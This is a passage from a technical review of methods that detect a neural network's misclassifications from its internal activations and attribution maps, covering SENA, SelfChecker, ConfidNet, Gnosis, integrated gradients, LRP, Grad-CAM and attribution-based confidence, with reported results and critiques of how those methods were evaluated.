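The method raises an alarm if a new activation pattern differs from a recorded one in more than a set number of positions. For example, a recorded pattern of 1, 0, 1, 1 and a new one of 1, 1, 1, 0 differ in two positions.

The monitor stores only ones and zeros, but the number of possible patterns doubles with every unit. Forty units allow about a trillion patterns, so an ordinary image will often produce one the monitor has not recorded. A generous limit prevents these false alarms but lets more errors through. Cheng and colleagues, who built an early monitor of this type, used only the second-to-last layer and a subset of units they considered important for the output. (A later section covers choosing or weighting units by attribution.) Converting activations to ones and zeros also discards their strength, so an activation of 0.01 counts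 the same as one of 10.

Myllyaho, Nurminen and Mikkonen (2022), in *Node co-activations as a means of error detection*, looked at pairs of units throughout the network instead. They define the co-activation rate of unit $n$ with unit $m$ as

$$\text{rate}(n,m) = \frac{\text{training images on which both are active}}{\text{training images on which } n \text{ is active}}$$

When a pair of units with a low rate, such as below 5%, is active together on a new image, the detector counts a rare co-activation. The error score is the total number of rare co-activations. The detector must store a rate for every ordered pair of units, or about 100 million rates for the study's convolutional networks, which have roughly 10,000 units.

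Myllyaho and colleagues tested the idea on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, leaving one class out of training each time. In a network trained without ankle boots, the median number of rare co-activations was 9,380 for right answers, 13,811 for wrong answers and 85,318 for the unfamiliar boots. But the average for wrong answers was only 4% higher than for right ones, and the highest count of all, 739,477, came from a right answer. In two of the four networks, the difference between right and wrong answers was not statistically significant. They conclude that the method is promising for detecting a change in the incoming data, but much less promising for detecting single mistakes. They also note that the record includes training images the network got wrong, which could make some harmful pairs look normal.

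SENA, a monitor by Ferreira, Guerin and colleagues (2023), in *SENA*, keeps the activations' actual values and uses errors from the training data to set its threshold. For each class, it collects the second-to-last layer's activations on correctly classified training images and keeps the tenth that lie in the densest region, $R_c$. It then compares two sets of distances, those among these representatives and those from the representatives to misclassified images of the same class. Where the two sets overlap, it takes the mean of the overlapping distances plus one standard deviation as the threshold $\alpha_c$. For a new image with predicted class $c$, it raises an alarm if

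$$\frac{1}{|R_c|}\sum_{r \in R_c} \lVert \phi(x) - r \rVert > \alpha_c$$

SENA sets this threshold using a different kind of error from the kind the monitor receives in use. For "jaguar", it uses jaguars that the classifier called something else. In use, the "jaguar" monitor receives images that the classifier called jaguars, so the errors among them are other animals.

Ferreira and colleagues ran 38 experiments with new classes, damaged images and adversarial attacks (tiny changes designed to cause errors). They scored each monitor by the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 if the alarms match the errors perfectly and about 0 if they are unrelated. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and house numbers as the new classes, SENA scored 0.60 and the maximum softmax probability scored 0.33. On high-contrast house numbers, softmax did better, scoring 0.46 to SENA's 0.28. Overall, SENA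 ranked well on new classes and attacks, but on damaged images it was not clearly different from the output-based scores.

Two features of these tests favour SENA. Every image from a new class is an error by definition, so the new-class experiments largely test how well a method detects unfamiliar images. The researchers also chose the softmax threshold on the classifier's training data, where errors are rare and confidence is unusually high. A poor threshold lowers the Matthews coefficient even if the ranking is good. The study does not report separate results for errors on ordinary test images, but its finding that activations for right and wrong answers can be very similar is relevant to them. Some misclassified images lie closer to correctly classified images than the correctly classified images lie to each other.

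### SelfChecker and the vote among layers

The detectors so far mostly measure how unusual an image's activations are. *Self-Checking Deep Neural Networks in Deployment* (Xiao, Beschastnikh and colleagues, 2021) introduced SelfChecker, which finds the class that each layer's activations resemble most and compares it with the network's final answer. The idea came from earlier work by Kaya and colleagues, who found that a network can reach the right answer in an inner layer and then change it to a wrong one.

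The first step estimates a density for every combination of layer and class. SelfChecker runs the training images of a class through the network and records each layer's activations. It averages each filter's output over the image in the convolutional layers and drops units that barely vary. It then places a small bell curve over every recorded example and adds the curves up, a method known as kernel density estimation. For a single activation $v$ and $m$ recorded examples $v_1, \dots, v_m$, the estimate is

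$$\hat f(v) = \frac{1}{mh}\sum_{i=1}^{m} K\!\left(\frac{v - v_i}{h}\right)$$

where $K$ is the bell curve and $h$ sets its width. For a whole layer, the bell curve has as many dimensions as there are remaining units. The density is high where many training images of that class produced similar activations. When a new image arrives, each layer votes for the class with the highest density.

Next, SelfChecker chooses which layers vote. For each class the network can predict, it tries every combination of layers on a separate labelled set and keeps the one with the best F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of the share of errors that trigger an alarm and the share of alarms that are correct. A network with 16 layers has 65,535 combinations. On CIFAR-100 the labelled set has only about 100 images per class, so the search could easily pick a combination that did well by luck.

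The vote itself is simple. SelfChecker computes

$$\delta = \frac{\text{selected layers that vote for the predicted class}}{\text{all selected layers}}$$

and raises a first alarm if $\delta$ is 0.5 or less. Xiao and colleagues illustrate this with a handwritten 6 that a three-layer network read as a 1. The layers voted 1, 6 and 6, so $\delta$ is 1/3 if all three are selected, and the alarm is correct. For a 3 that the network read correctly, the votes were 3, 3 and 2, which gives 2/3 and no alarm.

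A further check then confirms or withdraws the alarm. For each predicted class, SelfChecker has an additional set of layers for each class the image might really belong to. It weights each set's votes by how common that mix-up was in the labelled set and how well those layers identified it. The class with the highest total becomes its "advice". If the advice matches the network's answer, SelfChecker cancels the alarm. A parallel procedure can raise an alarm where the first vote raised none.

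This check removes many false alarms but misses a few more errors. For a 20-layer network on Fashion-MNIST, false alarms fell from 323 to 91, and the number of errors caught fell from 402 to 376 out of 726.

The table shows averages over ten combinations of network and dataset, from MNIST to CIFAR-100. The false-alarm averages for the three rival methods are calculated from the paper's individual results.

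| Detector | What it reads | Errors caught | Right answers flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SelfChecker | Densities in selected layers | 60.6% | 2.0% | 68.1% |
| ConfidNet | The last features before the classification layer | 54.3% | 4.0% | 59.3% |
| DISSECTOR | Small classifiers trained on inner layers | 60.1% | 7.7% | 57.8% |
| SELFORACLE | How well a second network can reconstruct the image | 10.7% | 5.3% | 10.3% |

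A VGG-16 network misclassified 783 of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. SelfChecker caught about 386 of these errors and wrongly flagged about 107 correct predictions. SELFORACLE is a weak baseline here because it was designed for video from self-driving cars.

The table has no row for the maximum softmax probability. Xiao and colleagues justify using a different signal by noting that 63% of their VGG-16's errors on CIFAR-10 had a probability above 0.80. But Hendrycks and Gimpel showed that probabilities can be far too high and still generally rank right answers above wrong ones. Corbière and colleagues also used VGG-16, so their results allow a rough comparison. At a threshold that flagged 5% of right answers, the maximum softmax probability caught 53% of the errors on CIFAR-10 and 32% on CIFAR-100. SelfChecker caught 49% on CIFAR-10 while flagging 1.2% of right answers, and 84% on CIFAR-100 while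 flagging 6.6%. This suggests that SelfChecker has a real advantage, which is surprisingly large on CIFAR-100. But the two groups trained their networks separately, and only a test of both scores on the same network could confirm it.

SelfChecker stores the activations of all training images at every layer, and it took 36 milliseconds per image on VGG-16, compared with 1 millisecond for ConfidNet. Its densities and layer choices are valid only while new images resemble the training data. Its advice is of little use as a replacement for the classifier's answer, since following it raised accuracy by 0.14 percentage points on average with 10 classes and lowered it by about 0.65 points with 100 classes.

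### Which layer to read, and what pooling discards

SENA and ConfidNet read the activations of the second-to-last layer. The network computes its logits directly from these activations, so they contain everything the maximum softmax probability depends on. Earlier layers may contain evidence the network later discarded, such as the two votes for a 6 in Xiao and colleagues' example. These layers also respond to simple features like edges and colours, which many classes share.

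Using more layers does not always improve a detector. Xiao and colleagues tested this on Fashion-MNIST with VGG-16, without the second check. A vote among all layers caught 209 of 625 errors with 230 false alarms, while a vote among the selected layers caught 317 with 329 false alarms. Random selections of the same size caught 280, but with 482 false alarms. The selected layers caught about 50% more errors than all layers did, and in both cases just under half of the alarms were correct.

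Convolutional layers output a grid of values for each filter, and most detectors pool each grid, usually by averaging it. On the 10-by-10 grid of the radiograph study's DenseNet-121, a filter with a value of 100 at one position and 0 everywhere else has the same average as one with a value of 1 at all 100 positions. A small bright spot and a faint haze over the whole lung could therefore produce the same average. Averaging also discards location, so the detector can't distinguish a response on the animal from the same response on the foliage. Taking the maximum instead would preserve the strong isolated response but lose its position and extent.

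The base classifier often pools its last layer in the same way before computing the logits. A detector that reads the grid before pooling can use spatial information that the classifier discards, but it has a hundred times as many inputs and needs far more labelled examples.

### Training a detector on right and wrong answers

A probe is a small model trained to predict correctness from activations. The simplest version is a logistic model:

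$$\hat c(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot \phi(x) + b)}}$$

Training adjusts the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ so that $\hat c$ is close to 1 for right answers and close to 0 for wrong ones. A probe can learn which units matter for errors, whereas a distance treats all unusual activations as suspicious. For ViT-B/16, only 769 numbers need to be stored. However, an accurate classifier's calibration set may contain only a few dozen errors, and a probe with 769 adjustable numbers can fit that many perfectly without finding anything that holds for new images.

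ConfidNet addresses this shortage by training the detector to predict the probability that the base classifier gives to the true class, which is known for labelled images. If the classifier assigns 0.90 to "jaguar" and 0.08 to "leopard" for a photograph of a leopard, the detector's target is 0.08. If the photograph shows a jaguar and the probabilities are the same, the target is 0.90. When the target is above 1/2, the classifier's answer must be right, because no other class can have a higher probability. When it is below $1/K$, where $K$ is the number of classes, the answer must be wrong. Between these values, a right answer and a wrong one can have the same target, although Corbière and colleagues found very little overlap in practice.

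The detector is a network of five layers attached to the classifier's second-to-last layer. Its training minimises the average squared difference between its output $\hat c(x_i)$ and the target:

$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\hat c(x_i) - P(y_i \mid x_i)\right)^2$$

This target distinguishes a correct answer with a probability of 0.55 from one with 0.99, while right-or-wrong labels are the same for both. On CIFAR-10, the detector had an AUPR-Error of 0.499 when trained on the true-class probability and 0.480 when trained on right-or-wrong labels. The maximum softmax probability had an AUPR-Error of 0.454.

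Corbière and colleagues trained ConfidNet on the classifier's own training images and, separately, on a held-out set of 10% of the data. The table gives the AUPR-Error for each choice.

| Test set and classifier | Maximum softmax probability | ConfidNet, fitted on training data | ConfidNet, fitted on held-out data |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, one hidden layer | 0.377 | 0.573 | 0.334 |
| MNIST, small convolutional network | 0.351 | 0.439 | 0.342 |
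| SVHN, small convolutional network | 0.482 | 0.507 | 0.480 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 0.454 | 0.499 | 0.489 |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 0.720 | 0.737 | 0.739 |

Held-out data is the usual choice for training, but ConfidNet trained on it scored slightly or clearly below the baseline on three of these five tests. The cause is the number of errors in each set. On MNIST, the classifiers are more than 97% accurate on both sets, so a held-out set of 6,000 images contains fewer than 180 errors, and the much larger training set contains more. On CIFAR-100, the classifier is 95.6% accurate on its training images and 66.0% on held-out ones. The 45,000 training images therefore contain about 2,000 errors and the 5,000 held-out images about 1,700, and ConfidNet performs almost equally well when trained on either set. A larger held-out set would supply more errors but leave fewer images for training the classifier.

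Errors on training images may also be unrepresentative. When a network has fitted nearly all its training data, its remaining errors are mostly on the hardest or mislabelled examples, whereas on new images it also gets many ordinary examples wrong. Xiao and colleagues attribute ConfidNet's weaker results in their comparison to the shortage of training errors.

Part of ConfidNet's gain comes from a second training stage rather than from reading the base classifier. In this stage, Corbière and colleagues copy the classifier's feature layers and adjust the copy to predict confidence better. On CIFAR-100, the detector reached an AUPR-Error of 0.727 with the original activations and 0.737 with the adjusted copy, and the second stage accounted for more than half of its improvement over softmax. Its gains in failure AUROC were also small, from 0.915 to 0.921 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.857 to 0.863 on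 CIFAR-100. FD-Shifts later found much larger differences in both directions.

### Gnosis: reading a whole written answer

Language models that write long answers produce far more activations per answer than an image classifier. They write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token has its own list of activations at every layer, called a hidden state. *Can LLMs Predict Their Own Failures?* (Ghasemabadi and Niu, December 2025) introduces Gnosis, a detector that reads these hidden states and estimates whether the finished answer is correct. The language model itself stays unchanged.

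Gnosis uses two kinds of signal, one of which is the last layer's hidden states. It converts these states into a sequence of 192 steps, regardless of the answer's length. Small filters then detect local patterns along the sequence, and another network condenses the patterns into one description.

The other signal comes from attention, which a language model uses to mix information from earlier tokens into the current one. Each layer has several attention heads, and each head produces a table of weights with one row and one column per token. Gnosis shrinks each table to 256 by 256 and summarises it with a small image network and fixed statistics, such as how widely the attention is spread and how much of it goes to nearby tokens. It then combines the summaries across heads and layers. A final small network uses the descriptions of both signals to estimate the probability that the answer is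 correct. Gnosis has about 5 million parameters.

For training, Ghasemabadi and Niu had each language model answer about 14,000 maths problems twice and 40,000 trivia questions once, and compared the answers automatically with the known solutions. The models make many mistakes, so this avoids the shortage of training errors that affects ConfidNet. The smallest model, Qwen3 1.7B, answered 34% of the trivia test questions correctly. The table gives the failure AUROC on Qwen3 1.7B's answers to competition maths, trivia questions, and MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge that was not used in training.

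| Detector | Maths | Trivia | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the token probabilities | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| Probe on the final answer token's hidden state | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Skywork reward model (a separate model with 8 billion parameters) | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| Gnosis, hidden states only | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| Gnosis, attention only | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Gnosis, both | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.80 |

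The single-token probe performs much worse, which suggests that evidence of an error is spread over the whole answer. Crude pooling also lowered performance in the paper's tests of the design. On the hidden states alone, the full version had an AUROC of 0.92, while a simple and much smaller network that averages all tokens first had 0.82. The difference in size may explain some of that gap, but replacing only the final pooling step with an average still lowered the AUROC to 0.89. Shrinking the attention tables to 64 by 64 lowered the attention-only version from 0.92 to 0.68.

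Ghasemabadi and Niu claim that Gnosis consistently outperforms large external judges, but their results include exceptions. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much larger model used as a judge, scored higher than Gnosis on Qwen3 1.7B's trivia answers (0.90 against 0.87) and on gpt-oss-20B's maths answers (0.92 against 0.85). The evaluation also excludes cases in which the model gave no valid final answer. This removed 36% of the maths cases for Qwen3 8B, many of which an operator would count as failures.

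Attention weights are activations rather than attributions in the sense used here. An attribution refers to a chosen output, such as how much a particular token raised the score of the answer "42". An attention weight describes how strongly one head draws on a token at one step, and later layers may ignore what the head passes on. The model computes these weights while producing any answer, just as it computes its other activations. Combining attention weights with hidden states in Gnosis improves on hidden states alone by 0.03 on maths and not at all on trivia, so the gain comes from adding one kind of activation to another.

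## How is attribution computed, and how does it become a feature?

An attribution method estimates how much each pixel or internal unit contributed to one number the network has computed, called the target, such as the logit for "jaguar".

Most attribution methods use gradients. A forward pass computes the output from an input. A backward pass works from the target back towards the input and computes how fast the target would change if each value in the network changed slightly. This rate is the gradient. One backward pass gives the gradients for every pixel and unit, so these methods need little compute even for very large networks.

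### Gradients and contributions

The simplest attribution map shows the size of the gradient at each pixel, $|\partial S_c/\partial x_i|$, where $S_c$ is the target for class $c$ and $x_i$ is the pixel's value. Nielsen, Dera and colleagues (2021) point out in *Robust Explainability* that such maps look noisy. One remedy, SmoothGrad, adds random noise to several copies of the image and averages their maps.

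A gradient measures sensitivity, which is different from contribution. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate this with a model that predicts someone's capital from two investments, $C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$. The gradients are 1.05 and 10, so an extra dollar earns far more in the second investment. But if the person put 1,000 dollars into the first and 10 into the second, the first contributed 1,050 dollars and the second only 100. Multiplying each gradient by its input gives these contributions. The same product for an internal unit with activation $a_j$ is gradient × activation:

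$$A_j = a_j \, \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial a_j}$$

For the last list of activations, this product is exactly what each unit contributes to a logit. Each logit is a weighted sum of those activations plus a constant, so the gradient is the weight. A unit with an activation of 2 and a weight of 1.5 for the "jaguar" logit adds 3 to it.

In earlier layers, the product can be badly wrong because of a problem called saturation. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The output rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and then stays there. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, so the attribution is also zero, even though changing $x$ to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0.

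### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues solve the problem by averaging the gradient along a path. They choose a baseline input $x'$ that stands for the absence of information, such as a black image, and move in a straight line from it to the real input $x$. The attribution of pixel $i$ is

$$IG_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

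In the example above, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 on the second half. Multiplying the average gradient, 0.5, by the distance, 2, gives an attribution of 1, which equals the rise in the output.

This agreement holds in general. The attributions always add up to the difference between the target at the input and the target at the baseline:

$$\sum_i IG_i(x) = S_c(x) - S_c(x')$$

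This property is called completeness. It follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus, because adding up a function's slopes along a path gives its total change.

A program approximates the integral with a sum over evenly spaced points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the total within 5% of the correct value, although a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. If the total is far from the value that completeness requires, the program needs more points.

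The baseline affects the result. With a black baseline, a black pixel gets no attribution because the factor $x_i - x'_i$ is zero. This is a drawback for radiographs, where air is dark and some findings consist of air in the wrong place. Random noise is another option, but Sundararajan and colleagues found that a black baseline can give cleaner maps.

The same integral works for internal units. Lundstrom, Mevada and colleagues (2022), in *Explainability Tools Enabling Deep Learning in Future In-Situ Real-Time Planetary Explorations*, split the network at a layer into two parts, $H$ and $G$. The first part turns the image into the layer's activations $H(x)$, and the second turns those activations into class scores. The attribution of unit $i$ to class $j$ is

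$$A_{ij}(x) = H_i(x)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial G_j\big(\alpha H(x)\big)}{\partial H_i}\, d\alpha$$

The path now runs from a layer with every activation at zero to the layer's actual activations. Zero is a natural baseline because it is the lowest value a ReLU unit can take. A unit with zero activation gets zero attribution, and the layer's attributions add up to the class score minus $G$'s score for an all-zero layer. The program runs $H$ once and repeats only $G$, which saves a lot of computation if the split is near the end. If $G$ is only the final layer and the target is a logit, the gradient is constant along the path, so the integral reduces to gradient × activation.

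The halfway point on this path, where every activation is at half strength, may not correspond to any real image, but the network's gradients there can still affect the attribution.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, passes the target's score backwards through the network and divides it up at each layer. A unit in one layer receives "relevance" from the units it feeds in the next, in proportion to how much it contributed to each. If a unit has a relevance of 8 and its two inputs contributed 3 and 1, they receive 6 and 2. In the version that Nielsen and colleagues describe, unit $j$ receives

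$$r_j = \sum_k \frac{a_j w_{jk}}{\epsilon + \sum_{j'} a_{j'} w_{j'k}}\; r_k$$

where $w_{jk}$ is the weight from unit $j$ to unit $k$ in the next layer. The small number $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero.

Ancona and colleagues write almost the same formula, except that their denominator also includes the unit's bias, the constant it adds to its weighted sum. This small difference matters. Sundararajan and colleagues give two networks that always produce the same output but compute it differently:

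- Network A: $\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big)$
- Network B: $\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big)$

For $x_1 = 3$ and $x_2 = 1$, both output 1. The formulas give these attributions, with a baseline of zero for integrated gradients and a negligible $\epsilon$ for LRP.

| Method | $x_1$ and $x_2$ in network A | $x_1$ and $x_2$ in network B |
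|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 3 and −1 | 3 and −1 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.5 and −0.5 | 1.5 and −0.5 |
| LRP without the bias | 1.5 and −0.5 | 2 and −1 |
| LRP with the bias | 3 and −1 | 3 and −1 |

Without the bias, LRP's attributions add up to the output of 1 in both networks, but the total is divided differently in each. With the bias, LRP gives both networks the same attributions, which add up to 2. These attributions also equal gradient × input, and Ancona and colleagues prove that this is always true of LRP with the bias in networks whose only nonlinear function is ReLU. For such a network, a detector that used both methods would have the same features twice. Ancona and colleagues also found that LRP failed to produce meaningful maps with some other nonlinear functions, such as the sigmoid.

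LRP values depend on how the classifier is implemented, but this does little harm while the base classifier stays fixed. A retrained classifier could make nearly the same predictions with quite different LRP values, and a detector fitted to the old values might then fail.

### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM produces a coarse map from the last convolutional layer, where each filter still has a grid of activations. It averages the target's gradient over each filter's grid and uses this average as the filter's weight. It then adds up the weighted grids and sets negative values to zero:

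$$w_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{u,v}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial a^k_{uv}}, \qquad M_{uv} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k w_k\, a^k_{uv}\Big)$$

Here $a^k_{uv}$ is the activation of filter $k$ at position $(u,v)$, and $Z$ is the number of positions. For the radiograph study's DenseNet-121, the map combines 1,024 filters into 100 values, each covering 32 by 32 pixels. A map this coarse can distinguish the heart from the top of a lung but can't outline a small nodule.

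### Attribution patching

A more direct way to measure a contribution is to remove part of the input and run the network again. Occlusion replaces one pixel or patch with a neutral value and records how much the target falls. It needs a forward pass for every patch, which can take hours for a single image. Ancona and colleagues also show that patch size changes which parts of the image appear important.

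Activation patching does the same inside the network. It replaces a unit's activation with the value that unit took on a second input, then measures the change in the target. Testing a million units this way takes a million forward passes. Attribution patching estimates all of these changes from a single backward pass:

$$\Delta_j \approx (a'_j - a_j)\,\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial a_j}$$

where $a_j$ is the unit's activation on the original input and $a'_j$ its activation on the second. If a unit goes from 2 to 0.5 and the gradient is 1.5, the estimated change is −2.25. The estimate assumes that the gradient stays the same between the two values, so saturation affects it too.

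The second input acts as the baseline. A language researcher can write a sentence that differs from the original in one word, but a photograph arriving at a running system has no obvious partner. A blurred copy or the average activations over many images could serve instead. (Attribution graphs, which trace contributions between many parts of a language model, come up in a later section.)

The table compares the costs of the six methods for one target.

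| Method | What receives attribution | Baseline | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Pixels or units | None | 1 forward, 1 backward |
| Gradient × activation | Units | Zero, implicitly | 1 forward, 1 backward |
| Integrated gradients | Pixels, or the units of a layer | Chosen by the user | Usually 20–300 of each |
| LRP | Pixels or units | Zero, implicitly | 1 forward, 1 backward |
| Grad-CAM | Positions in the last convolutional grid | None | 1 forward, 1 partial backward |
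| Attribution patching | Units | Activations on a second input | 2 forward, 1 backward |

### Which output to explain

An error detector has to predict whether the classifier chose the right class over its rivals, and the logit of the chosen class is not always the best attribution target for this. Suppose two units in the last layer respond to the leopard photograph that the classifier labels "jaguar", one to the spots and the other to the foliage.

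| Unit | Contribution to "jaguar" | Contribution to "leopard" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spots | 3.0 | 2.8 | 0.2 |
| Foliage | 0.8 | −0.6 | 1.4 |

When the target is the "jaguar" logit, the spots appear to explain the answer, but the foliage accounts for most of the difference between the two logits. That difference seems the more promising target for error detection because it leaves out evidence that both classes share. Using it takes no more computation, since it is also a single number.

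Attribution can also target the softmax probability, but this probability saturates. The gradient of a probability $p$ with respect to its own logit is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.09 at a probability of 0.90 and about 0.01 at 0.99. The whole attribution map therefore weakens as the classifier becomes more confident, and a detector that used the map's overall strength would mostly duplicate the maximum softmax probability.

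A third kind of target is the training loss for a given label. Lundstrom and colleagues computed this loss from each image's true class and attributed it to individual units, to find which ones they could remove from a network that classifies photographs taken by a Mars rover. This works for pruning, which is done beforehand on labelled data, but an error detector in use can't compute the loss this way because it doesn't have the true class.

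Ancona and colleagues note that attribution studies usually take the correct class as their target, so a detector could easily end up using the true class by accident. With integrated gradients, the attributions would then add up to the true class's logit minus a baseline value. The detector could add the baseline value back and compare the result with the largest logit, and any shortfall would mean the classifier was wrong. Such a detector would look nearly perfect in the experiment but be impossible to use in practice, where the true class is unknown. Sundararajan and colleagues instead explain the highest-scoring class, which is always available. Attributions can also be computed from a loss at test time if the loss uses the predicted class as its label, or if the detector tries every class in turn.

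### From a map to a few numbers

A 320-by-320-pixel radiograph has 102,400 attributions, one per pixel. That is far too many to fit a detector on, so the attribution map has to be reduced to a short list of features.

For integrated gradients, the sum of the attributions' absolute values is a more useful measure of total size than their plain sum. By completeness, the plain sum equals the target's score minus its score at the baseline. The baseline score is the same for every image of a given predicted class, so the plain sum adds no information to the target's score. The absolute sum also captures evidence that cancels out in the plain sum. For example, attributions of +5 and −4 have the same plain sum as +1 and 0, but their absolute sum is 9 instead of 1, which shows strong evidence both for and against the target.

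**Concentration.** Dividing each absolute attribution by the total gives shares $q_i$ that sum to one. Their entropy, $-\sum_i q_i \ln q_i$, is low if a few places hold most of the attribution and high if it is spread evenly. Four regions with shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 have an entropy of 0.94, while four equal shares have an entropy of 1.39. Errors could have low entropy because the answer rests on a single misleading patch, or high entropy because the network detected no clear evidence anywhere.

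**Share in a region.** If another program can outline the animal or the lungs, the detector can calculate what fraction of the attribution falls inside the outline. Larger regions naturally receive more, so Chapagai and colleagues divide this share by the fraction of the image that the region covers, and call the ratio anatomical enrichment. The feature depends on the outline being correct and containing the relevant evidence. In a butterfly photograph from Sundararajan and colleagues, the leaf also received attribution, perhaps because cabbage butterflies often sit on leaves.

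**Stability.** The detector can shift or blur the image slightly, compute the attribution map again, and correlate the two maps. Nielsen and colleagues argue that a small change to the image that doesn't alter the answer should not change the attributions much. Using ten altered copies multiplies the computation by about ten.

**Agreement between methods.** The correlation between two attribution methods' maps of the same image can be used as a feature. Methods can disagree for reasons unrelated to errors, so disagreement is not always a sign that the answer is wrong.

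### Disagreement and randomised weights

Sundararajan and colleagues show that integrated gradients and Shapley values, which come from game theory, can disagree even on a simple function. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in output when that feature is switched from its baseline to its actual value, taken over every possible order of switching the features one at a time. For $\min(x_1, x_2)$, the smaller of two numbers, with inputs 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero, integrated gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$, while Shapley values split it equally between the two inputs. Both methods are complete, and Sundararajan and colleagues call preferring either result somewhat subjective.

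Chapagai and colleagues measured how much such differences affect a feature. They computed the chest enrichment score with Grad-CAM, SHAP (which approximates Shapley values) and LIME (which fits a simple model to the network's outputs on altered copies of the image). They then calculated rank correlations between the resulting scores, where 1 means that two methods put the cases in the same order and 0 means that their orders are unrelated.

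| Methods compared | DenseNet-121 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM and SHAP | 0.66 to 0.79 | 0.08 to 0.22 |
| LIME and SHAP | 0.06 to 0.45 | 0.51 to 0.62 |
| Grad-CAM and LIME | 0.06 to 0.45 | 0.08 to 0.22 |

Some cells give the range the study reports for two pairs together. LIME differs most from the other methods on the convolutional network, and Grad-CAM differs most on the transformer. A result for one attribution method on one network may therefore not apply to another method or network.

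Some maps may depend more on the image than on the network. Many methods multiply by the input, which makes the map sharper, but Ancona and colleagues point out that some of this sharpness may come from the original image. The weight-randomisation check tests for this by replacing some of the trained weights with random ones, recomputing the map and comparing it with the first map. If the map barely changes, it can't contain much information about what the network learned, so it is unlikely to reveal the network's particular mistakes. Chapagai and colleagues cite earlier work in which some attribution methods failed this check.

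Their own Grad-CAM maps passed the randomisation test. After they randomised the final layer, the correlation with the original maps was 0.03 for DenseNet-121 and −0.13 for ViT-B/16. When they also randomised the last block of layers, the correlations were −0.01 and 0.15. Passing shows that the maps depend on the trained weights, but maps that do could still look the same for right and wrong answers.

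### Attribution-based confidence

A method can use the attribution map to choose which parts of the image to alter, instead of summarising the map. *Attribution-Based Confidence Metric For Deep Neural Networks* (Jha, Raj and colleagues, 2019) introduced a score based on this idea. It requires only the trained network, not a calibration set or training data.

The procedure has four steps:

1. Compute the attribution $A_j$ of every pixel to the chosen class, for example with integrated gradients and a black baseline.
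2. Give each pixel a selection probability proportional to $|A_j/x_j|$.
3. Create many copies of the image, setting the selected pixels to the baseline.
4. Run the network on the copies. The confidence score is the fraction that keep the original answer.

Dividing a pixel's attribution by its value turns it back into a sensitivity. With a baseline of zero, $A_j/x_j$ is the average gradient along the path, which doesn't vanish through saturation as an ordinary gradient can. Suppose three pixels have values of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 and attributions of 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1. Their ratios are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.5, so the faint third pixel is as likely to change as the bright first one. The score is the fraction of copies that keep the answer, so it is 0.83 if 83 of 100 do.

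The published algorithm does not specify how many pixels to change in each copy. The selection probabilities sum to one, so selecting each pixel independently would change only about one pixel per copy, which would rarely change the classifier's answer for a large photograph. The paper's illustrations mask between 0.2% and 4% of the attributions.

The method works best against attacks with a printed patch. In one illustration, a photograph of a sailing boat keeps its correct label when the pixels with the highest attribution are masked. When the photograph includes a small patch designed to make the network label it "banana", masking those pixels often restores the original label. A related poster, *Self Improving Cyber Physical System Attribution Based Confidence ABC for Deep Learning*, reports that masking 0.4% of the attributions changed nearly 80% of the labels on images with such patches.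 The wrong label depends almost entirely on the small patch, so the pixels with the highest attribution are the right ones to remove.

Jha and colleagues also tested a digit classifier on unfamiliar images. The score was above 0.85 for 70% of ordinary MNIST digits, 26% of letters from notMNIST, and 19% of clothing pictures from Fashion-MNIST. When they rotated digits by up to 50 degrees, the score fell along with the accuracy. Integrated gradients worked better than plain gradients, and a method based on Shapley values worked slightly better than integrated gradients.

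These experiments test detection of unfamiliar and manipulated images. They do not report a failure AUROC for separating right from wrong answers on ordinary test images, and the 70% figure is discouraging for that purpose. A threshold of 0.85 would withhold 30% of answers on ordinary digits, but Hendrycks and Gimpel's digit classifier was wrong on only 1.7%. If Jha and colleagues' classifier was similarly accurate, nearly all the withheld answers were correct.

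The method may also have trouble with ordinary errors. If a network mistakes a leopard for a jaguar because of spots all over its body, removing a few spots may not change the wrong answer. Copies with missing pixels can also look unlike anything in the training data, and the answer may change for that reason alone. An answer with a small decision margin changes easily under almost any alteration, so the score partly duplicates the margin. The method also requires a lot of computation. With 50 points for integrated gradients and 100 copies, it takes 150 forward and 50 backward passes per image.

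### Introspective learning

Another approach measures how the network would have to change to give a different answer. In *Introspective Learning*, Prabhushankar and AlRegib (2022) pose questions such as "Why 5, rather than 0?" To answer this one, they label the image 0, compute the loss, and record its gradient with respect to the final layer's weights. They repeat this for every class, so the method doesn't require the true label.

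These gradients describe how the network's weights would need to change, so they are not attributions in the strict sense, which measure how much a pixel or unit contributed to the answer.

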